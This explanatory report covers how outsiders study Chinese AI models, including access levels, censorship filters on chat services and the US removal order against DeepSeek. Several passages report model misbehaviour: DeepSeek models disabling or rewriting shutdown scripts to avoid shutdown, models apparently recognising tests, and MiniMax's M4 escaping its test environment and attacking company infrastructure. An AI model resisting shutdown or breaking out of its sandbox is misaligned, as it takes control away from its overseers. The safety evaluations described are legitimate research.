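# Studying Chinese frontier AI from abroad: barriers to access, and what the models' outputs can show

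## Chinese frontier models and the ways to study them from outside

Chinese companies develop several of the world's most capable AI language models. Researchers in other countries study these models to find out how capable they are, whether a company can safely install one, how censorship works inside them, or what the Chinese government intends to do with AI. Few of these researchers ever see the inside of a Chinese laboratory, so they work with what the developers publish, sell or give away. How much they can learn depends a good deal on which of these they have.

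A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a question, it computes which fragment of a word is likely to come next, adds that fragment, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Its output is the text it returns, including the reasoning that some models write before they answer, if the provider shows it. The computation depends on the model's weights (also called parameters), which are billions or even trillions of numbers learned in training. In the long first phase of training, the model predicts the next fragment across an enormous body of text, the training data, and after each round of predictions an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct fragments slightly more likely. The developer then trains the model further on questions paired with good answers. This phase makes it an assistant and also teaches it what to decline. A model can sometimes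 reproduce a passage from its training data, but nobody can use the weights to list the documents it was trained on.

### Who releases what

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, usually without the training data. Two of the main Chinese developers publish the weights of their leading models. The Hangzhou start-up DeepSeek offers V4.1-Flash on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Moonshot AI in Beijing released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026). Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company behind the Qwen models, launched its flagship Qwen4-Max on 16 November but kept the weights closed, according to Stan's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (2026). MiniMax in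 Shanghai put its M4 model on sale on 3 December and hopes to publish the weights within a few weeks, after safety reviews, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026). The best account of the remaining three developers is ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*, from April 2026. At that time, Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, was releasing GLM-5-Turbo as a closed model, although it had made its name with open GLM models. Tencent sold its flagship Hunyuan models only as a hosted service, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, kept its video model Seedance 2.0 proprietary.

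Before 2023, foreigners could mostly only read about Chinese language models, because laboratories announced them in papers and press releases but kept the systems private. The first eight models with government approval, led by Baidu's Ernie Bot, opened to the public in August 2023, according to MERICS's *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*. The list of approved models later grew to 117. By the end of October 2026, the authorities had registered 1,245 generative AI services, according to ABC Color's *La china MiniMax lanza su nueva IA* (2026), though that figure counts services rather than separate models.

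*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) traces how Chinese laboratories that release downloadable weights first built on Llama, the open-weight model of the American company Meta, and then overtook it. The turning point was DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025, a reasoning model so cheap and capable that the chip maker Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any other company in US stock market history. R1 came with the MIT licence, whereas the licence for DeepSeek's model of a month earlier had limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use. That June, Baidu released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 models, although its chief executive had long argued for closed models. Between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads on Hugging Face, slightly more than American developers.

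In 2026 the movement became less even. Alibaba launched closed models in the spring, presented Qwen3.8-Max as an open-weight model in August, and closed its flagship again in November. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy, published by DeepSeek on 3 December, that sets out when the company would withhold a model's weights. DeepSeek approves the hosted service and the download separately, and compares each new model with its rivals in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. If the model is weaker than the strongest downloadable rival, it is released under standard procedures. If it matches that rival, DeepSeek must take measures against the risk, test the model without its protective filters, and get the consent of an ethics committee. If it reaches the level of the leading closed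 models in any area, the weights stay private unless the company can document a safety margin. Foreign researchers may therefore find DeepSeek's best model harder to access than its present ones if the company catches up with the American frontier.

### Five levels of access

Meinhardt and colleagues describe model release as a gradient, from systems that nobody outside the company can use to files that anyone can download. Outsiders can conveniently divide that gradient into five levels. The last row of the table describes what the developer can do, since outsiders do not normally have that level of access.

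| Level | Repeat a test | Switch off the service's filter | Inspect the internals | See the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published documents | No | No | No | Broad categories at most, as a rule |
| Consumer chat service | Only roughly | No | No | No |
| API | Yes, while the provider keeps that version running | Not on the developer's own service, as a rule | No | No |
| Downloadable weights | Yes, indefinitely | Yes, the download does not contain it | Yes | Rarely |
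| Internal records and unreleased models | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Published documents include technical reports, safety policies and model cards (short descriptions that accompany a release). They are the most direct source on how a company made its model, but the company chooses what goes into them. Companies vary widely in what they publish. Moonshot published a technical report with Kimi K3 in July 2026, together with the weights and key parts of its training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without a technical report or a model card, according to TecAdmin's *Qwen4-Max Released*. Even the open companies say little about training data. DeepSeek's public explanation of its training methods lists publicly available online content, data licensed from other providers, and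 question-and-answer pairs produced by its own researchers, a small portion of them possibly based on what users type. Readers cannot tell from this whether the sources included a particular newspaper or rival's chatbot.

A consumer chat service is the website or app that ordinary users see. Anyone who can get an account can ask it questions, though some Chinese services require a Chinese phone number. The reply depends on the model, any instructions the provider has placed before the user's question, and often a service filter, which is software outside the model that blocks or deletes prompts or answers. The user can't switch off the instructions or the filter. The provider can also change the model at any time. When DeepSeek updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October 2026, the new version went live on the web, in the app and on the developer platform together, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek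 pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model*. Someone who questioned the chatbot on the 16th and again on the 18th may well have tested two different models. All of these problems affect screenshots of single conversations, which are a popular form of evidence about Chinese AI.

An API is a programming interface that lets users send text to a model on the provider's servers and receive its answers. It makes proper experiments possible, because a script can send the same question hundreds of times, then change one word and send it again. Repetition matters because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next. Using an API is also cheap. At Alibaba's price for Qwen4-Max of $4.50 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, a thousand answers of a thousand tokens each cost $4.50.

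In October 2026, the Beijing safety group Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek's updated model through the public API, without special access or funding from the company, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. After a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when its instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. Showing this difference requires repeated runs with controlled wording. A weakness of the method is that the provider controls which version API users can test and for how long. Fangcun tested from 4 to 25 October, but DeepSeek released this version on the 17th, so the earliest runs must have been on older versions.

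The provider also decides how much of the output to show. Qwen4-Max returns part of its reasoning as an encrypted block, which the user cannot read but must send back unchanged in the next turn. If a model is open-weight, researchers can avoid the developer's service, because other companies can run the same weights on their own servers and sell access without the original filter. These companies may add their own filters or instructions, so careful researchers name the host as well as the model.

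Researchers can do the most with models whose weights they can download. The downloaded weights don't change, so a colleague can repeat a test on the same model years later. Researchers can also record the values computed inside the network as it produces an answer, and train the model further, for instance to make it refuse less often. The download doesn't include the chat service's filter, which runs on the provider's servers. Refusals, in which the model itself declines a request, come from training and so remain in the downloaded model. If the chat service blocks a question that the downloaded model answers, researchers can therefore tell that the block came from the service.

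A test that DeepSeek commissioned from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, shows how much guardrails, the protections that a provider adds around a model, can change the results. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and in 12% with them. In tests of deliberate attempts to break the model's safety rules, guardrails raised its scores by 18.2 to 47.3 points out of 100. Which figures are relevant depends on how the model is used. The results with guardrails describe what customers of the hosted service encounter, while those without are closer to what people get when they download the model and run it without added protections.

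Even when the weights are available, the largest models are hard to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, so running it requires several servers full of AI chips. University groups often use smaller related models instead, such as Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose weights Alibaba released on 4 December, according to Global Times' *MiniMax unveils AI model for Chinese chips*. That model has about 35 billion parameters, roughly a seventieth as many as Qwen4-Max, and results from it may not apply to the larger model.

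Downloading a model does not give outsiders access to the developer's training data, log of failed attempts or unreleased models. They learn about these through company disclosures or leaks. MiniMax disclosed that during development M4 had chained several software flaws together, escaped from its test environment and attacked the company's own infrastructure. MiniMax then reduced some of the public model's hacking abilities and reserved a separate Cyber edition for security research institutions that meet its requirements. Tests of the public version could not have revealed any of this. DeepSeek's new policy does not commit the company to publishing the full safety analyses for its most capable systems.

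### Four things an outsider may want to know

The level of access that a researcher needs depends on the question, and people tend to run four different questions together.

Capabilities are the easiest thing to study from outside, and API access is usually enough. Independent tests are useful because developers choose their own benchmarks. MiniMax reported that M4 matches the best Chinese and open models on most tasks, while the testing platform Vals AI ranked it 15th of 45 systems, including closed American models. Success on a fair test shows that a model has an ability, but failure is weaker evidence that it doesn't, since better instructions or tools might have brought the ability out. The results also apply only to the model tested, which, as with M4, may be weaker than the company's internal models.

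Studies of a model's behaviour examine what it tends to do when it could do several things, such as whether it refuses, flatters, slants its account of an event or ignores an instruction. The wording and language of the question and the route of access can all change the result, as the shutdown tests show. Models may also act differently when they are being tested. Fangcun and Concordia AI both found that DeepSeek's models often appeared to recognise a test, and both warned against reading their results as a forecast of normal use.

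A model's outputs give only indirect clues to its training data, the chips used, the cost, and whether the developer used distillation (training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model). If a Chinese model identifies itself as ChatGPT, its developer may have deliberately trained it on ChatGPT's answers, or the training data may have included web pages full of them. Weights help somewhat, for example when large parts of them match another model's. For most of the rest, outsiders depend on technical reports.

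The Chinese state and its military are the hardest subjects to learn about from a model, because the model comes from a company. The state regulates what goes into these models and what comes out, under rules that MERICS calls strict. But when a model declines a political question, the cause may be a legal requirement, a nervous company going further than the law requires, or the slant of the text the model learned from. The output looks the same in each case. Laws and procurement notices are better evidence here, since the state writes them.

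The same caution applies to interpreting the companies' decisions. ChinaTalk attributed Alibaba and Z.ai's turn to closed models in the spring of 2026 to a need for revenue, because Chinese laboratories raise far less capital than American ones, the state had put little money into open models, and giving the best models away does not pay for chips. An observer abroad could easily have suspected an order from Beijing, but Party newspapers continued to praise open source.

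## Registration and filters on Chinese chat services

A foreigner who wants to question a Chinese chatbot must first get an account, and then work out whether a missing answer is due to the model or the software around it. Both difficulties stem from Chinese law, under which one set of rules makes companies identify their users and another makes them responsible for what their models write.

### How a phone number identifies a person

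*Blocked by Numbers* (Ju et al., 2024), published by the US-funded internet freedom organisation Open Technology Fund, traces how China's real-name rule developed. Since 2010, the country's three state-owned phone companies have had to check the identity of everyone who buys a SIM card, and since 2019 buyers have also had to submit a face scan. A Chinese (+86) phone number can therefore be traced to a person. By 2016 the carriers had linked 92% of SIM cards to identity information, according to the industry ministry.

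Internet companies use this link to verify their users. In 2015 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, adopted the principle of "front-end anonymity/back-end identification", under which users may appear under any name as long as the company has verified who they are. Article 24 of the Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, extended the duty to verify to network operators in general. A company could comply by collecting scans of identity cards, but texting the user a code is simpler. If the user enters the code, the company has a phone number whose owner the carrier can identify, and it doesn't need to store the identity card. In 2024 the authorities proposed a national internet ID, which companies would have to accept as proof of identity.

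This method fails with foreign numbers. A German carrier doesn't give its customers' identity documents to the Chinese authorities, so a text message to a German number proves only that somebody has that phone. The rules neither exempt users abroad nor specify how companies should treat them. After 2017 the companies improvised. Some temporarily stopped opening accounts for foreigners, most social media platforms announced that overseas users would have to submit scans of identity documents, and the video platform Kuaishou pulled its app from app stores.

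### What happened to social apps

Ju et al. asked whether the rule had restricted access from abroad accidentally or deliberately. They went through the sign-up process of 62 popular Chinese social apps and found that 39 of them (63%) required a phone number. The study's headline figure of 75% fits only the apps that let users exchange information with each other (32 of 43).

They then checked 33 apps in 58 countries and territories outside mainland China, a total of 1,914 combinations. In 664 of these (35%), local users met a hard barrier. In 375 cases only the country's dialling code was missing from the sign-up page, in 231 only the app was missing from the local app store, and in 58 both were missing. Worldwide downloads of the affected apps fell by 82% between 2017 and 2023. Downloads of Chinese social apps without barriers also fell, by 40%, so the barriers can't be the whole explanation.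 The study recorded the barriers only in early 2024 and applied them to the earlier years, so it is hard to tell whether a given barrier came before or after the fall in downloads.

Ju et al. lean towards the view that the barriers are deliberate. They argue that the Communist Party has drawn a digital border against regions whose ideas it fears, while leaving channels open where it hopes to have influence. Their own counts by country fit this argument poorly. Users in the Dominican Republic met barriers on 17 of the 33 apps, more than users anywhere else, while users in the United States met them on eight and users in Taiwan on seven. WeChat, by far the most important of these apps for contact with China, had no recorded barrier anywhere. A government trying to keep out hostile opinion would be unlikely to restrict the Dominican Republic more than the United States or Taiwan. It seems more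 likely that each company decided which foreign markets were worth the trouble of verifying users, though pressure from regulators explains why companies had to verify users at all.

None of the 62 apps is an AI chatbot. But the study shows how differently companies apply the same rule, so nobody can deduce a chatbot's sign-up policy from the law.

### Which AI services accept foreigners

Chinese chat services commonly ask for a code sent by text message, and many accept phone numbers from only a few countries, or only from mainland China (+86). Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues encountered this restriction when they chose services for an audit in March 2025, described in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*. The five they chose (Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen) were all accessible from outside China at the time.

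DeepSeek is the clearest case of international sign-up. Under its *Terms of Use*, people register with an email address or a third-party account, and the British version, the *DSeek Terms of Use*, has the same clause. The same account also gives access to the API, according to the *Open Platform Terms of Service*, although DeepSeek reserves the right to vary features by jurisdiction. An older DeepSeek user agreement required registration "in real name" instead.

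Sign-up rules can also change suddenly. In January 2025, days after its chatbot became famous, DeepSeek limited new registrations to +86 phone numbers, citing large-scale attacks on its service, according to The Digital Insider's *DeepSeek restricts sign-ups amid ‘large-scale malicious attacks’*. It soon lifted the restriction, but a foreigner who tried to register in the interval could easily have concluded that DeepSeek was closed to users outside China.

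DeepSeek's terms apply only to DeepSeek, and it is uncertain which of Kimi, Qwen, Doubao and Z.ai still required a Chinese phone number or an identity check in 2026. Resellers of accounts and API access publish plenty of answers, but these contradict one another, and the resellers profit from the confusion. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) studies such sellers, mostly those who offer American models where the official service isn't available. It reports that they violate the providers' terms, rarely disclose a business registration, and make deceptive claims about which model the customer is getting. A researcher who buys access to "Kimi" from a reseller may therefore be testing a different model. The only good evidence of a provider's registration requirements is its own sign-up page, with the date it was viewed.

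In February 2025 the security company Feroot found code on DeepSeek's login page that linked to China Mobile, one of the three state-owned carriers, and two academics confirmed the link, as Fortune (2025) reported. One of them, Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary, saw no data going to China Mobile in his own tests and thought the connection probably became active only for some users or some ways of logging in. Given how Chinese registration works, the code could be there to verify Chinese phone numbers. Its presence doesn't show that China Mobile received anything about foreigners.

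### What the law demands of the answers

Chinese rules on generated content build on older internet rules. The Cybersecurity Law makes network operators responsible for what their users post. Provisions on online content from December 2019 prohibit, among other things, material that damages the national honour, spreads rumours, or disrupts economic or social order.

Two sets of AI rules then added duties for chatbot companies. The 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis" require them to label AI-generated content and to file their algorithms, security monitoring policies and emergency plans with the Cyberspace Administration. The 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values" and not to generate content that may harm national security or that other laws forbid. In July 2023 the authorities reportedly ordered at least two sites to stop offering generative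 AI because they hadn't met the legal requirements.

These rules are much harder to follow for a chatbot than for a social network, because the company must answer for text that hasn't been written yet. It can't remove every forbidden fact from billions of pages of training data, and a harmless question may draw out a forbidden answer. It can train the model to refuse, but not dependably. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) compares five Chinese models with five foreign ones on questions designed around the Chinese rules. The Chinese models refused 80% of the plain questions and the foreign ones 89%. The Chinese models refused 98% when the testers added an instruction that gave the model a dangerous persona, and 91% when the testers also told it not to refuse. A company that can lose its licence to operate over one answer therefore has good reason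 to put a filter around the model as well.

### How the audit located the filters

Ablove and colleagues tried to locate these filters in an audit they presented at a network security conference in February 2026. They wrote 80 politically sensitive questions with three experts on Chinese information controls, and put each into English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. A script then typed all 240 into the five services' websites as a person would, with web search switched on and a new chat for each question so that earlier questions couldn't influence the reply. They repeated this process to complete five runs between 9 and 16 March 2025, for a total of 1,200 tests per service.

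While the script ran, the researchers decrypted and recorded the traffic between their own browser and the company's server. A chat service sends its answer in pieces while the model is still writing, with labels that show the current stage. The researchers compared the recording with what the browser finally displayed to see how far each question got before something stopped it.

The team counted an input block if the server stopped before any search or writing had begun. Qwen's error message named the stage at which the block occurred. DeepSeek and Kimi sent a code that mentioned a content filter. Doubao and Baidu-Chat sent no such code, so the team looked for a combination of signs, such as a pop-up suggesting a change of subject when no search or answer had started.

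Some blocks came during the web search. Baidu-Chat sometimes displayed what it would search for and then stopped. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu-Chat also sometimes sent the browser a full list of search results but stopped before starting an answer.

Output blocks took effect after the server had started sending an answer. Asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen sent two sentences that named Xi Jinping, but the user ended up seeing a warning about inappropriate content. The text had already reached the user's computer, and for DeepSeek and Qwen the recordings often contained nearly the whole answer. Baidu-Chat sent complete answers, but the browser displayed as little as a word or two of them.

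Users can't reliably see these differences. When DeepSeek blocks a user's input, the block looks like an ordinary chat message, with no warning. Doubao cuts off a blocked answer with "Sorry, I can't answer your question", which looks like a refusal by the model.

### What the audit found

All five services blocked both questions and answers, but in very different amounts.

| Service | Questions blocked at least once, of 240 | Where most blocks fell |
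|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 186 | Output (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 117 | Output (53%), then after the search (32%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 | Input (89%) |

The same law applies to all five companies, yet Baidu-Chat blocked 13 times as many questions as Doubao. So the number of blocks reflects the company's choices as well as the state's demands. A filter has little to block if the model has already learned to give acceptable answers, so Doubao's low figure doesn't mean that its answers were frank.

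Input blocks were very consistent. DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao each blocked the same questions in all five runs. In both simplified and traditional Chinese, all four blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and a question about "May 35th", a coded way to write the date of the massacre, 4 June. Several services blocked a largely different set of questions in English. Output blocks were erratic. Of the 349 combinations of question and service that met an output block at least once, only 29 did so every time. This would be expected if the filter checks the answer, since the model words its answer differently on each run and only some versions set the filter off. A single attempt may therefore show a block that four others would not.

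DeepSeek answered 88% of the questions for which it skipped web search, but only 22% of those for which it completed a search. Search results may bring sensitive names into the answer, or DeepSeek may have searched more often on the most sensitive questions. Either way, a researcher who switches search off may get quite different results from one who leaves it on.

Ablove and colleagues also tried the services from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025 and found the same kinds of blocks, so foreign users encounter these filters too. But the results cover only one week in a fast-changing market, and all five services had changed in some way since that January.

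The team counted the models' own refusals separately from these blocks. In their recordings, a refusal is a short answer that the model finished and the service delivered without interference. They found 57 refusals, 36 of them from DeepSeek, for example in reply to a question about the Great Leap Forward. Baidu-Chat, Kimi and DeepSeek together produced more than 1,100 blocks. This comparison may understate how often the models would refuse, because a question blocked at the input never reaches the model.

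The refusals were also inconsistent, appearing on average in three runs out of five. The political slant of at least one answer varied too. The team asked Qwen in simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, the former foreign minister, had lost his post. In one run, Qwen replied that he hadn't been dismissed and that this was a normal rotation of officials. In the other four, it cited the announcement of his dismissal and reports of an affair. No filter intervened in any of the five runs, so the difference came from the model, and perhaps partly from the search results.

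### When the reasoning and the answer differ

Filters that leave an error message are easy to count. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) looked for less visible suppression by comparing DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning with its final answers.

In February and March 2025, they used DeepSeek's official API to ask R1, in Mandarin, to comment on each of 646 topics from China Digital Times, a website that archives articles censored in China. For comparison, they added 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2021 blockage of the Suez Canal. Only 12 of the 646 prompts (1.9%) produced no answer. Four of those returned the error message "Content Exists Risk", and eight returned an empty reply.

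In another 72 cases (11.1% of the total), R1's reasoning contained keywords from the topic but its answer contained none of them. These answers mostly concerned criticism of the government or its leaders and calls for collective action. Topics about courts and police, politics, and history had the highest rates, while the 22 topics on technology and the 15 on the environment produced no such cases.

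An answer can discuss a subject without repeating its keywords, so this kind of count is rough. The comparison group is also small. Even if its 20 topics had the same 11% rate as the sensitive ones, there would be about a 9% chance of finding no cases. Qiu and colleagues had better evidence in the share of keywords from the reasoning that also appeared in the answer, which was significantly lower for the sensitive topics. They also gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated its reply as the answer R1 should have given. R1's actual answers more often lacked words such as "transparency", "fact" and "government", but some of the missing words may reflect differences in how the two models write.

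The cause is harder to identify. If R1's reasoning deals with a protest but its answer is about something else, DeepSeek may have trained the model to change the subject, or software on its servers may have replaced the answer. The API returns the same text either way. Running the same 646 prompts on a downloaded copy of R1 would have helped to distinguish the two causes.

The usual terms for censorship don't distinguish a service's filters from a model's own refusals. Qiu and colleagues classify errors and empty replies as hard refusals. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tests models on Taiwan's sovereignty, calls any complete refusal to engage "hard" censorship and evasive answers "soft" censorship. These labels describe what the user receives, so a filter's error message and a model's polite refusal can both count as hard censorship, even though the company could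 remove the filter in an afternoon but would have to retrain the model to remove the refusal.

### How much of a gap can a filter explain?

For Kimi K3, test results give at least a partial answer. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models will write social media posts that promote claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media. Kimi K3 complied with 25% of requests, the lowest rate of any model not made by Anthropic. A low rate may be a sign of safety, but a model could also achieve one by avoiding political subjects, so the team ran two control tests.

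One test used 50 harmless political facts, for example that Finland and Sweden had joined NATO. The other used 50 factually grounded claims that are critical of China, for example that the military violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Each claim appeared in four different requests, so each test had 200 prompts. Another model judged whether the post kept the claim at full strength. Kimi K3 complied with 88% of the harmless prompts and 24% of the critical ones. Moonshot's API blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts before Kimi K3 could answer.

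The 64-point gap is a difference between percentages, and the 55 blocked prompts are 27.5% of the 200 prompts. Quelle and colleagues counted blocked prompts as refusals and excluded only requests that failed for technical reasons, so the blocks could explain part of the gap. Kimi K3's 24% compliance rate corresponds to about 48 of the 200 prompts, or 48 of the 145 that got through.

How much the blocks explain therefore depends on what Kimi K3 would have done with the other 55. Nobody knows this, but the possibilities have limits.

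| If Kimi K3 had received the 55 blocked prompts and complied with | Compliance on critical claims | Remaining gap | Points explained by blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 24% | 64 | 0 |
| 33%, as with the other critical prompts | 33% | 55 | 9 |
| 88%, as with the harmless prompts | 48% | 40 | 24 |
| All of them | 51.5% | 36.5 | 27.5 |

The blocks can explain at most 27.5 of the 64 points, or 43% of the gap, so at least 36.5 points come from prompts that the API let through. The blocks' real share is probably much smaller, because a filter presumably stops the most sensitive prompts, which Kimi K3 itself would have been most likely to decline or water down.

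Those remaining points may come from training or from a filter, since a filter can also work without an error message, as Doubao's apologies show. Quelle and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of a model's training from those of filters that act while it answers. They report no blocks of this kind for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had an even larger gap of 78 points. Z.ai's GLM 5.2 had a gap of only seven points, smaller than that of most of the American models in the test. A Chinese developer's model doesn't necessarily avoid criticism of China in English, at least not on every route by which foreigners can reach it.

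### The same model by another route

Even non-political questions can be blocked or answered depending on the route they take to the model. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, put 2,967 questions about companies' annual reports to 20 models. Moonshot's own API rejected 20 of the questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk". Kimi K2.6 answered all 20 when he sent the identical requests through another company's service, which passed them on to Moonshot's servers.

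The rejected questions show how crudely such a filter can work. Eight concerned the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose annual report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Two concerned Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions disruption from the Hong Kong protests, and six concerned Nintendo, for no reason that Spörer could find. DeepSeek's API rejected the same five questions about Kweichow Moutai for three DeepSeek models, with the same "Content Exists Risk" message that Qiu and colleagues had received in early 2025. Three models would be unlikely to reject exactly the same questions independently, so the cause was almost certainly a shared filter. Spörer calls all of these cases refusals, although the rejections did not come from the models themselves.

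If he had used only the other company's service, he would have reported that Kimi K2.6 answers everything. Using an intermediary doesn't always avoid the filter, though. Quelle and colleagues reached Kimi K3 through the intermediary OpenRouter, and Moonshot's filter still stopped their 55 prompts. A result for a hosted model therefore applies only to the route and date of the test.

A hosted service and its downloadable weights also need to be studied separately. Kimi's website blocked 49% of the questions in the 2025 audit at least once, but a company that runs a Kimi model on its own servers, without the website's filters, can learn very little from that figure. Similarly, a frank answer about Tiananmen from a downloaded DeepSeek model doesn't show that users of DeepSeek's app can read the same thing.

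Downloading the model doesn't remove all the restrictions, either. Naseh and colleagues found in 2025 that R1 avoided sensitive subjects in several languages and that this avoidance carried over to smaller models trained on its outputs, according to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*. A fair comparison between the chat service and the downloaded model needs the same model version, the same instructions, several runs of each prompt, and search switched off.

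## The US removal order against DeepSeek and other Western bans

Western governments have also put up barriers, mostly by restricting what their employees may install. A scientist at a US federal agency can find DeepSeek's weights on Hugging Face like anyone else, but the agency may have to ban them from its computers. The main reason is Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, in which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had.

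### How the order came about

DHS based the order on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, a law about government purchasing that grew out of a 2017 ban on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* describes the procedure. An interagency council investigates a supplier and can recommend that agencies stop buying the supplier's products (exclusion), take out those already installed (removal), or both. The recommendation goes to the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for military systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. Each can adopt, change or reject it. The supplier has 30 days to respond to the recommendation, and 60 days to challenge a resulting order in a federal appeals court. The council doesn't publish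 its recommendations, so the public sees only the orders.

The first such order came in September 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence banned the Swiss backup and security company Acronis from intelligence systems. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed the DeepSeek order on 24 July 2026. It took effect that day, but DHS did not make it public until 19 October, according to MeriTalk. CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* dates Mullin's letter to 26 June, but the other accounts give July.

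### Which agencies and products it covers

The order excludes DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from civilian purchasing, including lists of approved products and online marketplaces. The removal requirement is broader because agencies must also remove products that other companies built with DeepSeek's technology, according to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026).

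The order exempts the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War), the intelligence agencies and civilian agencies' national security systems. Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders excluding DeepSeek, without giving reasons. Those two orders are narrower than the civilian one, which also covers products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". TechRadar's *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* describes military and intelligence organisations as excluded from the civilian order, which could give the impression that they may still use DeepSeek.

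That phrase matters most for open-weight models, and nobody outside DHS can be sure what it means. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), an AI-written audit, reports that the six-page order does not contain the word "weights" or define "implementations". The phrase almost certainly covers a chatbot that an American vendor runs on downloaded DeepSeek weights. It is less clear whether it also covers a small American model trained partly on DeepSeek's answers, or ordinary software partly written with DeepSeek. Read literally, "developed using" could include both.

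The law firm Wiley's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (The Legal 500, 2026) explains that if a civilian agency's contract contains the relevant purchasing clause, the contractor must make a reasonable inquiry into whether it or a subcontractor supplied DeepSeek products to the government or used them while doing the work. The contractor must report anything it finds within three business days. Orders under the 2018 act don't cover internal or commercial work unrelated to a federal contract, according to JD Supra's *Understanding the Potential Anthropic Ban*, which discusses a possible order against the American developer Anthropic. A software company can therefore use DeepSeek in a product for hotels as long as it keeps DeepSeek out of its project for the Department of Agriculture.

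DeepSeek is also the only Chinese AI developer the order names. An agency that replaced it with Kimi or Qwen would comply with the order, although their developers, Moonshot and Alibaba, are subject to the same Chinese laws.

### Exceptions, and how Congress handled them

Agencies could ask DHS to exempt them from the order, waive parts of it or give them more time. According to ExecutiveGov (2026), they had to identify the order and product concerned, state the exception they sought, justify it on grounds such as the effect on mission-critical functions or the national interest, and describe how they would reduce the risk. Requests were due within 60 days of the order's issuance. Counted from 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, 27 days before the order became public. CyberScoop interpreted the rule as requiring agencies to apply 60 days in advance, which would mean they could still apply,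 but IBTimes UK and ExecutiveGov count from issuance.

The agencies presumably received the order in July, so the deadline may have caused them little trouble. Their contractors and university partners could not read the order until it was too late to ask an agency to apply on behalf of a joint project. It is also unclear how an agency that thinks of a new study in 2027 should proceed, although the Secretary has to review the order within a year and annually after that.

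Research isn't among the justifications that ExecutiveGov and IBTimes UK give as examples. An agency that wanted to study DeepSeek would have had to argue that the study was critical to its mission or in the national interest. This seems to apply even to CAISI, the government's centre for testing AI models, because it belongs to the Department of Commerce, a civilian department.

Congress had handled the problem differently in the defence act for fiscal 2026. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* reproduces the provision, which requires the Director of National Intelligence to write standards for removing "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" from national security systems that intelligence agencies or their contractors operate. The standards must include exceptions for national security purposes and research activities,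 and rules to limit the risk when an exception is used. The first version was due 60 days after the act became law.

Section 6604 includes an exception for research from the start, whereas under the DHS order each agency had to request one before a deadline. It is also narrower, since a file of weights on a disconnected computer probably isn't an "application or service". An intelligence analyst may therefore have clearer permission to test DeepSeek than a scientist at a civilian agency. But the exceptions in section 6604 apply only to the standards it requires. They don't bind DHS or automatically relax the separate order that the Director of National Intelligence issued under the 2018 act.

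### Agencies, states and foreign governments

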